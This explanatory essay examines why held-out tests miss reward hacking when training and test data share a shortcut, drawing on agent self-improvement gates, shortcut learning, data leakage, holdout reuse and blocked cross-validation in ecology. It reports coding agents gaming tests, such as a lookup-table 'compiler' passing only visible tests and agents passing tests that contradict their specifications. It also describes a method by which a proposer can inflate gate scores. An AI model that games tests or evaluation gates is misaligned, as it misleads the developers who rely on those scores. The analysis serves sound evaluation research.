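# Why held-out tests miss reward hacking when they share the shortcut

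## Held-out tests, gates and reward hacking

A held-out test checks a trained system on examples that its developers kept out of its training. Machine learning depends on such tests because nobody writes the rules of its programs, called models, by hand. Instead, a training procedure adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples. A developer who wants a model to recognise pneumonia collects labelled chest X-rays, trains the model on most of them, and counts how often it is right on the rest. A high count gives some reason to trust the model on new patients.

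Much automated work now relies on the same check. Software agents propose hundreds of changes to programs, prompts and models, and a fixed rule keeps the changes that raise a score. This works as intended when the only way to raise the score is to do the job better. Often there is also a shortcut, and if it works on the held-out examples as well as the training examples, the test will not reveal it.

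### Training, validation and test sets

A model nearly always scores better on its own training examples than on new ones. As an extreme example, suppose the labels are coin flips and the "model" is a table that stores each training example with its label. The table scores 100% on the training examples and about 50% on new ones. The *Cross-validation* guide for the Python library scikit-learn describes a model that merely repeats labels like this, and calls testing on the training data a methodological mistake. Ordinary models have a milder form of the same fault, because training picks the settings that do best on one particular sample, and they do best partly by luck. This is called overfitting. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (Arlot and Celisse, 2009) traces the observation to Larson in 1931.

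The remedy is to split the data. The developer trains the model on *m* of the *n* examples and averages its loss, a penalty for each answer, over the other *n* − *m*. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the error rate.

A single split leaves part of the data unused for training, and the score depends on which examples end up in the test set. Developers with little data therefore often use k-fold cross-validation, which Geisser introduced in 1975 as an alternative that requires less computation than leaving out one example at a time. The developer divides the examples into *k* parts of about equal size, trains on all but one, scores the model on the part left out, and repeats until each part has been left out once. The estimate is the average of the *k* scores. With 100 examples and *k* = 5, the developer trains five models instead of one, each on 80 examples,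 and scores each on the other 20.

Developers also use held-out scores to choose between candidates, so they need a third set. They fit each candidate on the training set, compare candidates on the validation set, and measure the winner on the test set, ideally once. Suppose fifty candidates are each right 80% of the time, and the validation set has 400 examples. Chance alone typically moves each score by about two percentage points either way. If the candidates' mistakes were unrelated, the best of the fifty would typically score four or five points above its true accuracy, and a fresh test set would remove this bias. Validation and test sets are both held-out sets, or holdouts, but a validation set becomes a less reliable measure after developers have used it to make hundreds of choices.

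Held-out testing assumes that the examples come from one distribution and that the training and held-out parts are independent of each other, as Arlot and Celisse state. The held-out part can then stand in for new data. A random split, which assigns each example to a part by chance, makes the two parts resemble each other, but it cannot make either resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. This is one reason ecologists often hold out whole regions instead.

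### The gate

A gate uses a score to accept or reject a change. When a person or program proposes a change to the current version, the gate scores the changed version and keeps it if the score has risen enough. Otherwise, it restores the previous version.

Jaber and Jaber (2026), in *AutoKernel*, describe a loop of this kind in full. It speeds up GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations, such as multiplying two matrices, on a graphics processor. The proposals come from an agent, here a language model that can edit a file and read the results. One round goes as follows:

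1. The agent edits the best kernel so far, using the record of earlier attempts.
2. The system checks that the edited kernel still computes the right answer. It tries a small input, then eight to ten input sizes in three number formats, then numerically awkward inputs, then the same input three times over, then sizes that are not powers of two. A single failure rejects the edit.
3. If the kernel passes, the system measures its throughput, the amount of work it does per second.
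4. If throughput is more than 1% above the previous best, the edit stays. If not, the system reverts it.
5. The system logs the result and begins again, until it meets a stopping rule such as five reverts in a row or two hours on one kernel.

A round takes about 90 seconds, so a night's run makes 300 to 400 attempts without human intervention. Jaber and Jaber do not let the agent modify the benchmark, to prevent it from gaming the evaluation. This rules out the most direct way to get a false improvement. It would not by itself stop a kernel from becoming fast only at the sizes in the benchmark, because every round uses the same benchmark.

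AutoKernel copies its loop from autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and there the gate does use a held-out score. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent modifies the script that trains a small language model, runs the training for about five minutes, and checks the model's error on validation data. It commits the change if the error fell and rolls it back if the error rose. Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reports 700 experiments in two days, of which 20 yielded improvements. Karpathy then applied the 20 changes to a somewhat larger model, which trained 11% faster. This result is stronger evidence than the gate's decisions because it shows that the gains did not depend on the small model where the agent found them.

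Karpathy expects the method to spread to "any metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". *The Hitchhiker's Guide* attributes the method's success to a signal that is "scalar and unambiguous". The signal clearly shows whether the number went down, but no step in the loop checks whether a lower number means a better model.

Some gates require more evidence. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent that worked on edits to itself at night and, on most nights, withdrew them. The one edit it kept did clearly better in five tests and worse in none, and the tests included tasks the agent had not used to develop it. A rule like this protects well against edits that pass by luck. It also gives some protection against edits that help only on the tasks used to develop them, depending on how different the unused tasks are.

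### Measured scores and true objectives

The *measured score* is the number that a gate compares, and the *true objective* is what the developer wants the system to do in use. The two are rarely the same. For example, passing tests stands in for working code, and high user ratings for helpful conversation. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) argues that this gap exists for every automatic check, because people cannot write down everything they want in advance and often notice an omission only when they see a counterexample.

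*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score in a way that does not serve the true objective. The term comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. In a well-known case, a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting bonus items and never followed the course. The phrase was already in use when Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave it what they describe as its first formal definition. Let J₁(π) be the true reward that a policy π (a way of behaving) can expect, and J₂(π) its reward under the proxy, the stand-in that the system is optimising. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

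J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, somewhere among the available policies there is a step that looks like an improvement and makes things worse.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 2. Switching from the second plan to the first raises the robot's score but does less good. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, no change of plan can raise the score while doing less good, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe, but Skalse and colleagues show that this rarely happens. When every policy is available, including those that choose at random, a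 pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is constant.

By that standard nearly every useful measure is hackable, so the definition can show that hacking is possible but not that it has happened in a given system. Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, proposed a narrower test. They start from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and call the proxy hackable if the policy that scores best on it earns less true reward than the base policy. This suits gates fairly well, because the version already in use can always serve as the base.

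### A compiler that does not compile

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, while a second set stayed hidden. One task was to build a compiler for the language C, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, instead ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored what they printed in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each input in the table and produced a program that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

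The search procedure around the agent made matters worse because it selected candidates by their visible test scores. It chose the table over a genuine 7,900-line compiler that Codex had written earlier in the same run, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A gate on the hidden tests would have chosen the compiler, because the table passed none of them. The table is a more elaborate version of the coin-flip table, and held-out tests exist to catch exactly this failure.

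Other gaps between visible and hidden scores are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues use the gap as their measure of reward hacking, but one of their examples is a database program whose failure they do not regard as deliberate. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because it handled each command separately and failed when a query combined them. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) are more cautious in *Countdown-Code*. They do not treat passing visible tests and failing hidden ones as enough, and look for code that copies values from the tests or returns fixed answers. This caution seems right, because a gap shows how much the visible score overstates the program's performance, and an unfinished program can also have a large gap.

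*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the ambiguity by changing the tests so that they contradict the instructions. An agent might have to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. Any program that passes therefore violates the specification. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set, although its instructions gave the specification priority over the tests.

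This analysis doesn't depend on what the model meant to do. NIST, the US standards institute, says in a 2025 account of cheating on evaluations that the validity of a measurement depends on whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent. By that standard, a simple image classifier, which has no plans, can exploit a measure just as a coding agent can.

### Cows on grass

A *shortcut* is a cue or behaviour that raises a model's score where the developer measures it, without the model doing the intended task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) brought scattered findings together under the name *shortcut learning*. They noted that the phenomenon already had other names, such as dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic by watching its questioner. Their plainest example is a classifier trained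 to recognise cows in photographs. Most of the cows in the training photographs stood on grass, so grass was a good predictor of "cow", and the classifier failed on cows in other places, such as a beach.

They also trained a simple neural network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but when the researchers put the shapes in other positions, it fell to random guessing because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fitted the original images: one based on shape, one on location and one on the number of white pixels. Nothing in those images showed that the researchers intended the rule based on shape.

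The grass classifier and the lookup-table compiler both score without doing the task, but a random holdout exposes only the compiler. Its table contains answers to the visible tests only, so it fails the hidden ones. The grass rule works on any photograph in which cows stand on grass, including photographs the classifier has never seen, and a random split of the same collection will put plenty of those in the holdout. Coding agents also have shortcuts that work on new tasks. The Qwen Team describe agents that search the internet for the published fix to a software bug, which can work on a new task whenever the fix is online.

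In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) applies the term "reward hacking" to both classifiers and agents. His example is a pneumonia classifier that identified which hospital had taken an X-ray. He counts this as reward hacking because one measure stood in for another, even though the training involved no reinforcement learning. From here on, the hospital cue is the shortcut, and using it to score is the reward hacking.

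When a gate accepts a candidate on a held-out score, the developer learns that the candidate did better on examples outside its training, but not why. The candidate may have become better at the task, or it may have found a shortcut that also works on the held-out examples because they share entities, a link between cue and answer, or a grader with the training examples.

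## What a held-out score measures when the shortcut is shared

The lookup-table compiler failed its hidden tests, but the grass classifier would pass a random holdout easily. Three premises explain the difference:

1. The held-out examples come from the same distribution as the training examples.
2. The same grader scores both sets, whether it is a list of labels, a test suite, a judge or a reward model.
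3. The shortcut earns score on new examples from that distribution under that grader, so it does not depend on having met the particular examples before.

When all three premises hold, the held-out score includes the shortcut's full gain, because a point earned by the shortcut counts the same as a point earned by doing the task. The grass rule satisfies all three, but the compiler's table fails the third because its stored answers fit only the visible tests. The argument is deductive, so the conclusion can be false in a particular case only if one of the premises is false there.

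Developers usually satisfy the first premise on purpose, since held-out testing assumes that the training and test data come from the same distribution. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) points out that what a model learns may work on such a test set and still fail on data from a different distribution. The second premise holds almost by default, because developers seldom build a second grader.

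The third premise has to be checked case by case, and it often fails. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of reward hacking by coding agents, used held-out tests as one of its detectors. In three cases, Anthropic's Claude Code passed both the visible and the held-out tests with a heuristic that did not solve the problem in general. The held-out tests missed this for the reason the argument predicts: the problem's test cases were poorly distributed, so the hidden cases had the same gaps as the visible ones. On problems with a clear specification, no other reward hack passed every held-out test, so held-out tests did well on that benchmark.

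### Two gaps, one of them visible

Let *S* be a system's score on its training examples. Let *M* be its expected measured score, meaning the average the grader would give it over an endless supply of new examples from the same distribution. Let *V* be its true value, meaning how well it meets the true objective in use, on the same scale. Then

S − V = (S − M) + (M − V).

This is an identity, since it only adds and subtracts *M*. It splits the developer's total error into two parts. The overfitting gap, *S* − *M*, is how much the training score overstates the system's performance on new examples of the same kind. The objective gap, *M* − *V*, is how much the measured score would overstate *V* even if the developer knew *M* exactly.

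A held-out score estimates *M*, and subtracting it from the training score estimates the overfitting gap. The objective gap can't be calculated from these two scores, because neither measures *V*. The compiler's table failed every hidden test, so nearly all of its error was in the overfitting gap. The grass classifier would have similar training and held-out scores, and all of its error would be in the objective gap.

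### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a gate has to choose between two classifiers for a yes-or-no question. One follows a cue that matches the correct label in 95% of the collected data. The other does the intended task and is right 80% of the time, with mistakes that have nothing to do with the cue. In use, the cue matches the label only half the time, while the intended rule is still right 80% of the time. The gate has 2,000 held-out cases from the collected data, and on average they divide like this:

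| Cases | Cue rule right | Intended rule right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,900 where the cue matches the label | 1,900 (100%) | 1,520 (80%) |
| 100 where it does not | 0 (0%) | 80 (80%) |
| All 2,000 held-out cases | 1,900 (95%) | 1,600 (80%) |
| In use | 50% | 80% |

The standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a score, is about half a point for the cue rule and just under one point for the intended rule. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of about one point, so chance is very unlikely to explain a 15-point lead, and the gate picks the cue rule. If the intended rule was already in use, the gate has recorded a 15-point gain for a change that causes a 30-point loss.

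The held-out set contains evidence against this choice. On the 100 cases where the cue is wrong, the ranking reverses, with scores of 80 percent against 0, and the standard error of the 80 is only four points. The overall average hides this because those cases are a twentieth of the set. A developer could score them separately, but only after suspecting the cue, and any remedy has to deal with that difficulty.

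Collecting more held-out data of the same kind makes the test more likely to rank the shortcut above the intended rule. With 20 cases, the intended rule would come out ahead by luck about 4% of the time. With 100 cases the chance is below one in a thousand, and with 2,000 it is negligible. A larger sample brings each score closer to its expected value, and the shortcut's expected score is higher. Geirhos and colleagues also note that shortcut opportunities persist when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because even very large and varied collections contain systematic biases.

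*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) built a dataset with this structure from four binary features. Within each training domain, a spurious feature predicted the label better than the reliable one, but its relation to the label changed from domain to domain. A linear model put most of its weight on the spurious features and was 97% accurate in training but 57% accurate on a new domain.

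The gap can be wider with real photographs. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) trained ResNet18, a standard image network, on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. The network scored 99.36% on validation images from the same distribution and 27% on an out-of-distribution test set. Early in training, the scores were already about 95% and 20%, so anyone watching only the validation score would have seen rapid progress.

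A shared shortcut always inflates the score of a system that uses it, but it does not always misrank the candidates. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) compared models on Colored MNIST, handwritten digits whose colour correlates with the label. When few training labels were wrong, the models that did better on the training distribution also did better on a test set with a weaker colour link. When many were wrong, the relation turned negative, and choosing by in-distribution score tended to pick the worse model. On satellite images with wrong labels, the relation stayed positive if training stopped before the model had fitted all of them. In the 95/80 example, the order reverses because the cue is more accurate than the intended rule on the collected data. If the intended rule had been right 97% of the time on that data, the gate would have selected it.

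### Shared units, shared associations and shared graders

A held-out set can share a shortcut with the training set in three ways, and each bears on a different premise.

*Shared units* let memorisation satisfy the third premise. Suppose a hospital supplies ten X-rays for each of 200 patients, and the developer holds out a random fifth of the images. The chance that a held-out image has none of the patient's other nine images in the training set is 0.2⁹, less than one in a million. A model that recognises patients by their ribs and recalls their diagnoses will score well on the holdout and fail on new patients. The held-out score estimates performance on further images of the same 200 people. That is a different *M* from the one the developer wanted, so the score misses part of the overfitting gap.

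Errors of this sort are common in research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, study the broader category of data leakage, in which the way researchers collect, sample or prepare data creates a spurious link between inputs and answers. They found that earlier reviews had reported such errors in 17 fields, affecting 329 papers. They also re-examined civil war prediction, where several papers had claimed that complex models far outperform logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, and found that all of those claims failed to reproduce because of leakage.

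*Shared association* depends on the first premise. The cue is correlated with the label throughout the collection, so a test set drawn fairly from it contains the same correlation, even if no patient, photograph or near-duplicate appears in both training and test data. Removing duplicates therefore has no effect on it. Holding out whole groups, as ecologists do with regions, helps only if the correlation differs between groups. If every hospital in the collection marks its sickest patients' scans in the same way, a model can use the mark on scans from a hospital that was not in its training data.

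*Shared grader* concerns the second premise. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) lists loopholes in a reward model or verifier, and tasks with few possible answers, such as multiple-choice questions, among the common sources of reward hacking. A grader that checks only the chosen letter gives a correct answer the same mark whether the model guessed it, got it from a cue or worked it out, even on held-out questions. Holding out a different country, year or user does not help if the same faulty grader marks the new examples, because it still gives undeserved points.

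The objective gap can be divided to show where the last two kinds of sharing enter. Let *T* be the system's true value on the collected data, the score that a faultless grader would give it there. Then

M − V = (M − T) + (T − V).

M − T is the grader's error, which a shared grader inflates. T − V is the loss from moving from the collected data to use, which a shared association inflates. In the 95/80/50 example, the labels were correct, so the grader's error was zero and the cue rule's entire 45-point gap came from the change of conditions.

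### Two objections

An independent random holdout gives an unbiased estimate of the measured score *M*, but it can still systematically favour a shortcut. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that because the model does not depend on the held-out examples, its score on them is a valid estimate of its accuracy on the data distribution, and the developer can put a confidence interval around it. The cue rule's expected measured score is 95%, and the holdout estimates it without bias. The gate's comparison is also unbiased, since it estimates a difference in measured score, which is 15 points. The bias comes in when the developer reads that number as the difference in true value, which is minus 30.

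A harder objection to answer is that a shortcut does no harm as long as the system's use matches the data. This is right if the cue is stable. If the cue also matches the label 95% of the time in use, the cue rule makes a quarter as many mistakes as the intended rule, and a developer who wants correct labels should prefer it. The cue rule stays ahead as long as the cue matches more than 80% of the time, which is the intended rule's accuracy. If only some uses resemble the collected data and the cue matches half the time in the rest, the cue rule wins when more than two thirds of uses resemble the data. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations* quotes researchers who include this condition in their definitions, counting a correlation as spurious when it loses its predictive power under a change of distribution.

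Even when a cue is stable, the developer has to know that it is, and the holdout provides no evidence of this. The cue rule is also wrong on every case where the cue misleads, which may mean every patient at one clinic, while the intended rule spreads its errors evenly.

The objection fails when the fault lies in the grader. A cue can be useful where it holds, but a wrong answer is still wrong even if the grader will always accept it. Suppose a judge model marks an answer as correct whenever it cites a source, and a candidate learns to add invented citations. The measured score rises from 70% to 90%, while the share of correct answers stays at 70%. Even if conditions in use match the test data exactly, so that the loss from changed conditions, T − V, is zero, the grader's error, M − T, is still 20 points. Users receive the same wrong answers as before, now with invented citations.

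### Wearing out a holdout

Readers may confuse a shared shortcut with the better-known problem of overfitting to a validation set. Once a validation set has guided too many choices, its estimate of *M* is biased, because its earlier results have shaped the model.

Dwork and colleagues simulated how far this can go. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes, and assigned the labels at random, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was fairly large and had the same sign in both sets. The analyst then built a classifier that combined, by vote, the 500 of these with the strongest correlations in training. It scored over 63% on both the training set and the holdout. The analyst had never trained on the holdout in the ordinary sense, but had used it to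 check attributes one at a time, and each check slightly favored attributes that matched the holdout labels by chance. Cross-validation would not have prevented this, because it would also have used the same data to pick the attributes and to judge the result.

Fresh examples from the same source separate the two problems. The random-label classifier falls to 50% on them, while the cue rule still scores 95% on every new sample.

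The two also respond differently to a larger holdout, which reduces the inflation from selection but not the cue rule's 45 points. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran loops in which a language model rewrote its own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a fixed selection set. The final score overstated accuracy on other held-out items by 13 to 20 points when that set had 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it had 256. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) reports a stress test that used the same 20 examples to suggest changes and to validate them. The average validation gain was 24.44 points, which the separate test set did not match.

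In practice, reusing a test set has often done less damage than theory allows. The best-known evidence is *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019). Researchers had tuned models against the public validation set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, for almost a decade. Recht and colleagues collected 10,000 new images from Flickr, the original source, and followed the original selection procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new images, a drop they divided into three parts: an adaptivity gap from tuning to the old test images, a distribution gap from differences between the collections, and a generalization gap from random sampling.

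Sampling error was at most about one point, so it could not explain the drop. To separate the other two parts, the paper compared many models. If tuning to the old images had produced the later gains, newer models should have lost more accuracy on the new images. Instead, the ranking hardly changed, and each point gained on the old set went with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. The paper concluded that reuse of the old test set was an unlikely cause and that the new images were slightly harder. When the new set included only the easiest candidate images, accuracies were almost the same as on the old set.

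This is good evidence that a much-used test set can still rank models correctly on data of the same kind. It provides little evidence about shared shortcuts, because the replication deliberately kept the same source and selection procedure. For example, if cows in Flickr photos usually stand on grass, they would do so in both collections.

Experiments with research agents gave a similar result. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents based on Anthropic's Claude search for better models on eight datasets. A second agent then received the training data and a description of the winning strategy in as few as 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but had no access to the validation set. It largely reproduced the first agent's performance. A description that short can hold little information about particular validation examples, so the gains must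 have come from something more general. When the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the agents did overfit, but the extra validation score disappeared when another agent worked from the short description.

The method detects dependence on particular examples, but a shortcut can also be a general rule. An agent given the four-word instruction "Classify by the background" could rebuild the grass classifier with the same held-out score.

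### How much feedback a holdout can give

Several methods let developers reuse a holdout safely by releasing less information about it. Thresholdout, from Dwork and colleagues, compares a model's average on the training set with its average on the holdout. If the two are close, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the holdout agrees. If they differ, it returns the holdout average with random noise added and counts the query against a limit.

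*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) presents a similar rule for public competitions, where hundreds of teams submit entries that are scored on one test set. The leaderboard changes only when an entry beats the previous best score by a set margin, and then it shows a rounded score. Otherwise the entrant sees the previous best score again. For *k* submissions and *n* test examples, the error in the best score grows no faster than (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so even a very large number of submissions does limited harm.

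Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to gates in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* They distinguish three causes of false acceptance: picking the luckiest of several candidates in a round, testing over many rounds, and using earlier results to design later candidates. Their gate, REUSE, reports to the proposer only which candidate it accepted, if any, and requires stronger evidence as the run goes on. In 200-round searches for a better classifier, up to 20.7% of the acceptances by competing gates were false, and none of REUSE's were. With 2,000 evaluation examples, REUSE's final improvement was 7.02 points, against 7.04 for a gate that took the best candidate each time.

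Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, gives a formula for the price of feedback, as part of a study of language models that optimise GPU kernels. Let *N* be the number of evaluation cases in the pool, *B* the range of possible scores, *k* the total feedback in bits, and β the accepted risk of error. Define

r = B√(((k + 1) ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / (2N)).

With probability at least 1 − β, no candidate's expected score lies more than *r* below its score on the pool. To prove this, note that *k* bits of feedback allow at most 2ᵏ different complete messages. Each complete or partial message leads to a candidate that was fixed before the pool was drawn, so there are at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ candidates. For each one, a standard inequality bounds the probability that its pool score exceeds its expected score by more than *r*, and adding up these probabilities gives the formula. The proposer affects the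 bound only through the number of bits received, so the proposer's cleverness and intentions do not matter.

Gallego works through an example of a search with ten rounds, one bit of feedback per round, three evaluation configurations and β = 0.05. The margin of error *r* is then about 1.33B, which is wider than the whole range of possible scores, so the score on the pool guarantees nothing. Reducing the margin to 0.1B would take about 530 configurations. If each round instead returns three full-precision numbers, the total feedback grows to 1,920 bits, and the same margin requires about 67,000 configurations.

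Gallego also proves that a proposer with one-bit answers can actually inflate a score at the formula's rate, √(k/N), if its programs can recognise which type of case they are running on. The proposer asks which of two equally likely types is more common in the pool, builds a program that does well on that type and badly on the other, and repeats this for further pairs. The final program scores higher on the pool but is no better on average over the distribution. In a simulation with 48 cases of 12 types, six such answers inflated the score by about 14 points out of 100.

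Dwork and colleagues, Blum and Hardt, Sun and colleagues, and Gallego all define true performance as the average score the grader assigns over the distribution that supplied the evaluation examples. In Gallego, the pool consists of independent draws from a distribution called P₀. These guarantees therefore limit the distance between a pool score and *M*, but not the difference *M* − *V*.

The cue rule would easily be certified, even though it is right only half the time in use. After ten one-bit rounds on 2,000 held-out cases, with β = 0.05, *r* is about 5 points, so a pool score of 95% certifies an expected score of at least about 90%. With 200,000 fresh cases from the same source, *r* shrinks to half a point and the certified score rises to about 94.5%.

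## Blocked cross-validation in ecology

More held-out cases from the same source cannot expose a shortcut that works throughout that source. Ecologists face this limit when they make maps. They measure something, such as the weight of the trees, at a limited number of sites and train a model to predict it from data that exist everywhere, such as climate records and satellite images. The model then fills in the rest of the map. A random split tests the model on sites scattered among the training sites, but much of the map may be far from any of them. Many ecologists therefore hold out whole regions.

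### Neighbours on both sides of a split

*Spatial autocorrelation* means that nearby places tend to resemble each other more than distant places do. Bahn and McGill (2007), in *Can Niche‐Based Distribution Models Outperform Spatial Interpolation?*, distinguish two sources of it in the distribution of a species. One is the environment, since rainfall and soil also tend to be similar at neighbouring sites. The other is the organism's behaviour. A plant that spreads slowly from where it first arrived will grow in clusters even if the climate is the same everywhere.

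To measure autocorrelation, ecologists take all pairs of sites that are a distance *h* apart and compute

γ(h) = ½ × the average of (zᵢ − zⱼ)²,

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the values at the two sites. A plot of γ against distance usually starts low, because close neighbours differ little, and then levels off. The distance at which it levels off is the *range*. Within the range, the value at one site helps to predict the value at the other.

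Suppose a researcher has measured all 2,500 cells of a 50 by 50 grid and runs a random 10-fold cross-validation. A typical cell has eight adjacent cells, each with a 90% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that all eight are held out with it is about one in a hundred million. If the range is ten cells, a test cell in the middle of the grid has 316 other cells within range, and the model has trained on about 284 of them. No cell is on both sides of the split, but each test cell has near copies in the training set, much like the X-rays from the 200 hospital patients.

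The same thing happens with other kinds of structure, as Roberts, Bahn and colleagues (2017) describe in *Cross-validation strategies for data with temporal, spatial, hierarchical, or phylogenetic structure*. An antelope population is usually about as large as it was the year before, hyenas in one group move together, and closely related species have similar bodies. A random split by year, sighting or species puts these related observations in both the training and test sets.

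### Dependent errors and stand-in predictors

Roberts and colleagues separate two problems that such structure causes. In one of their examples, a lizard reached an archipelago at a single point and spread from island to island. If the lizard is common near that point and rare far away, whatever the climate, a model that predicts the same number everywhere will be too low near the point and too high far from it. Its *residuals*, the differences between observed and predicted values, will then be similar on neighbouring islands. This is the first problem, because standard regression assumes independent errors, and when they are dependent its confidence intervals are usually too narrow. The standard remedy is to build the dependence into the model.

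The second problem arises when the researcher adds climate data. Climate also varies gradually across the archipelago, so some combination of temperature and rainfall will roughly match the distance from the lizard's starting point. The model will use that combination even if climate has no effect on the lizard. Its errors shrink and lose their pattern, so the first problem seems solved. Roberts and colleagues call this overfitting with non-causal predictors, and consider it the more insidious problem because it is easy to miss.

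They also explain why such a model passes a test on a random split. Its predictions "may perform fine" as long as the non-causal predictors keep the same relation to the real causes. That relation holds across the lizard's archipelago, so the climate model will do well on any further site there. In another archipelago, where the lizard arrived from a different direction, the model could fail completely. Climate stands in for the history of the species here, as grass stood in for cows. A random split preserves that relation in every part of the data, whereas holding out a distant group of islands may break it.

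*Overfitting* therefore covers more here than memorising individual answers. The climate model has learned a pattern that really exists in the surveyed area but need not hold outside it.

A species distribution model can score well even when its predictors have nothing to do with the species. *Paintings predict the distribution of species* modelled where 509 European species live, using either real climate and terrain data or made-up predictors derived from paintings. By the usual statistics, most of the models based on paintings were rated good, and some scored better than the models based on real data. The two kinds of model were easier to tell apart, on average, when the data were split to test whether a model transferred to other areas.

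### Simulations with a known true error

Blocked splits usually give worse scores than random ones, but a worse score is not necessarily more accurate. Field studies seldom have an independent sample to show which score is closer to the true error, so Roberts and colleagues simulated data for which they could measure that error.

They generated 100 landscapes, each a grid of 50 by 50 cells. The abundance of an imaginary species in each landscape depended on four autocorrelated environmental variables, through interactions, limiting factors and disease. They predicted abundance with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. To find the true error, they trained a model on one landscape, used it to predict the other 99, and averaged the errors. Real effects carry over to the other landscapes because all 100 follow the same rules, but a chance correlation between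 the species and an irrelevant variable does not.

*Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) reused and extended the design. In its version, the models received seven variables. Three helped determine the outcome, and the other four were included only to make overfitting possible.

In the original experiment, random cross-validation and testing on the training data both gave error estimates well below the true errors. Holding out blocks of cells gave estimates much closer to the true errors, particularly when Roberts and colleagues excluded test cells whose environment had no counterpart in the training data.

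A second study used real animals. Roberts and colleagues had satellite positions for 43 female elk in Alberta, Canada, and modelled which habitats the elk preferred. They compared three ways of making five folds:

- Each elk contributed 20% of its recorded positions to every fold.
- All of an elk's positions went into one fold.
- All of an elk's positions went into one fold, and elk in different folds had home ranges that did not overlap.

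The random split made the model look outstanding. When the researchers held out whole animals, the scores were clearly lower and varied much more from fold to fold. Separating the home ranges as well did not lower the scores further, which suggests that the dependence lay within individual animals and that neighbouring elk were no more alike than any other two. The random split gave too favourable a score even though the model already included a term for each elk, the standard statistical remedy for this dependence.

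The third experiment is the most relevant to gates, because the score was used to choose between candidates. Roberts and colleagues simulated 50 related species whose body mass depended on latitude through a curve with three parameters, and added random variation that was more alike in closely related species. They then used each method to choose among eight curves of increasing complexity. The worst methods, which included random cross-validation and ordinary regression with a standard penalty for complexity, found the right structure in only 12–18% of 100 runs, compared with the 12.5% expected from picking a curve at random. These methods usually selected a curve that was too complex, because the extra bends could follow groups of related species, and each group had members in both the training and held-out data.

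Holding out whole branches of the family tree worked well. A regression that modelled relatedness directly gave the correct choice most often, in 60% of runs, but its error estimates were still too low.

### Blocks, buffers and the autocorrelation range

A *block* is a group of neighbouring observations that the researcher holds out together, such as a square on a map, a run of years or a herd. Each block can be its own fold, or the researcher can assign several scattered blocks to each fold, for instance in a checkerboard pattern, so that the training data still cover most environments.

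Test sites near the edge of a block are still close to training sites. A *buffer* deals with this by excluding training sites within a chosen distance of any test site. In *buffered leave-one-out* cross-validation, the researcher holds out one site at a time for testing, excludes all other sites within a circle around it, and trains on the rest.

In the simulated landscapes, the residuals were autocorrelated over about ten cells. A buffer of that radius was enough for a good error estimate, because it put every test cell out of range of the training data. Blocks had to be substantially larger than the range, because test cells near the edge of a block are still close to training cells. In a block of 10 by 10 cells surrounded by training cells, no test cell is more than five cells from the training data. In a block of 20 by 20, only the four central cells of the 400 are as much as ten cells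 away.

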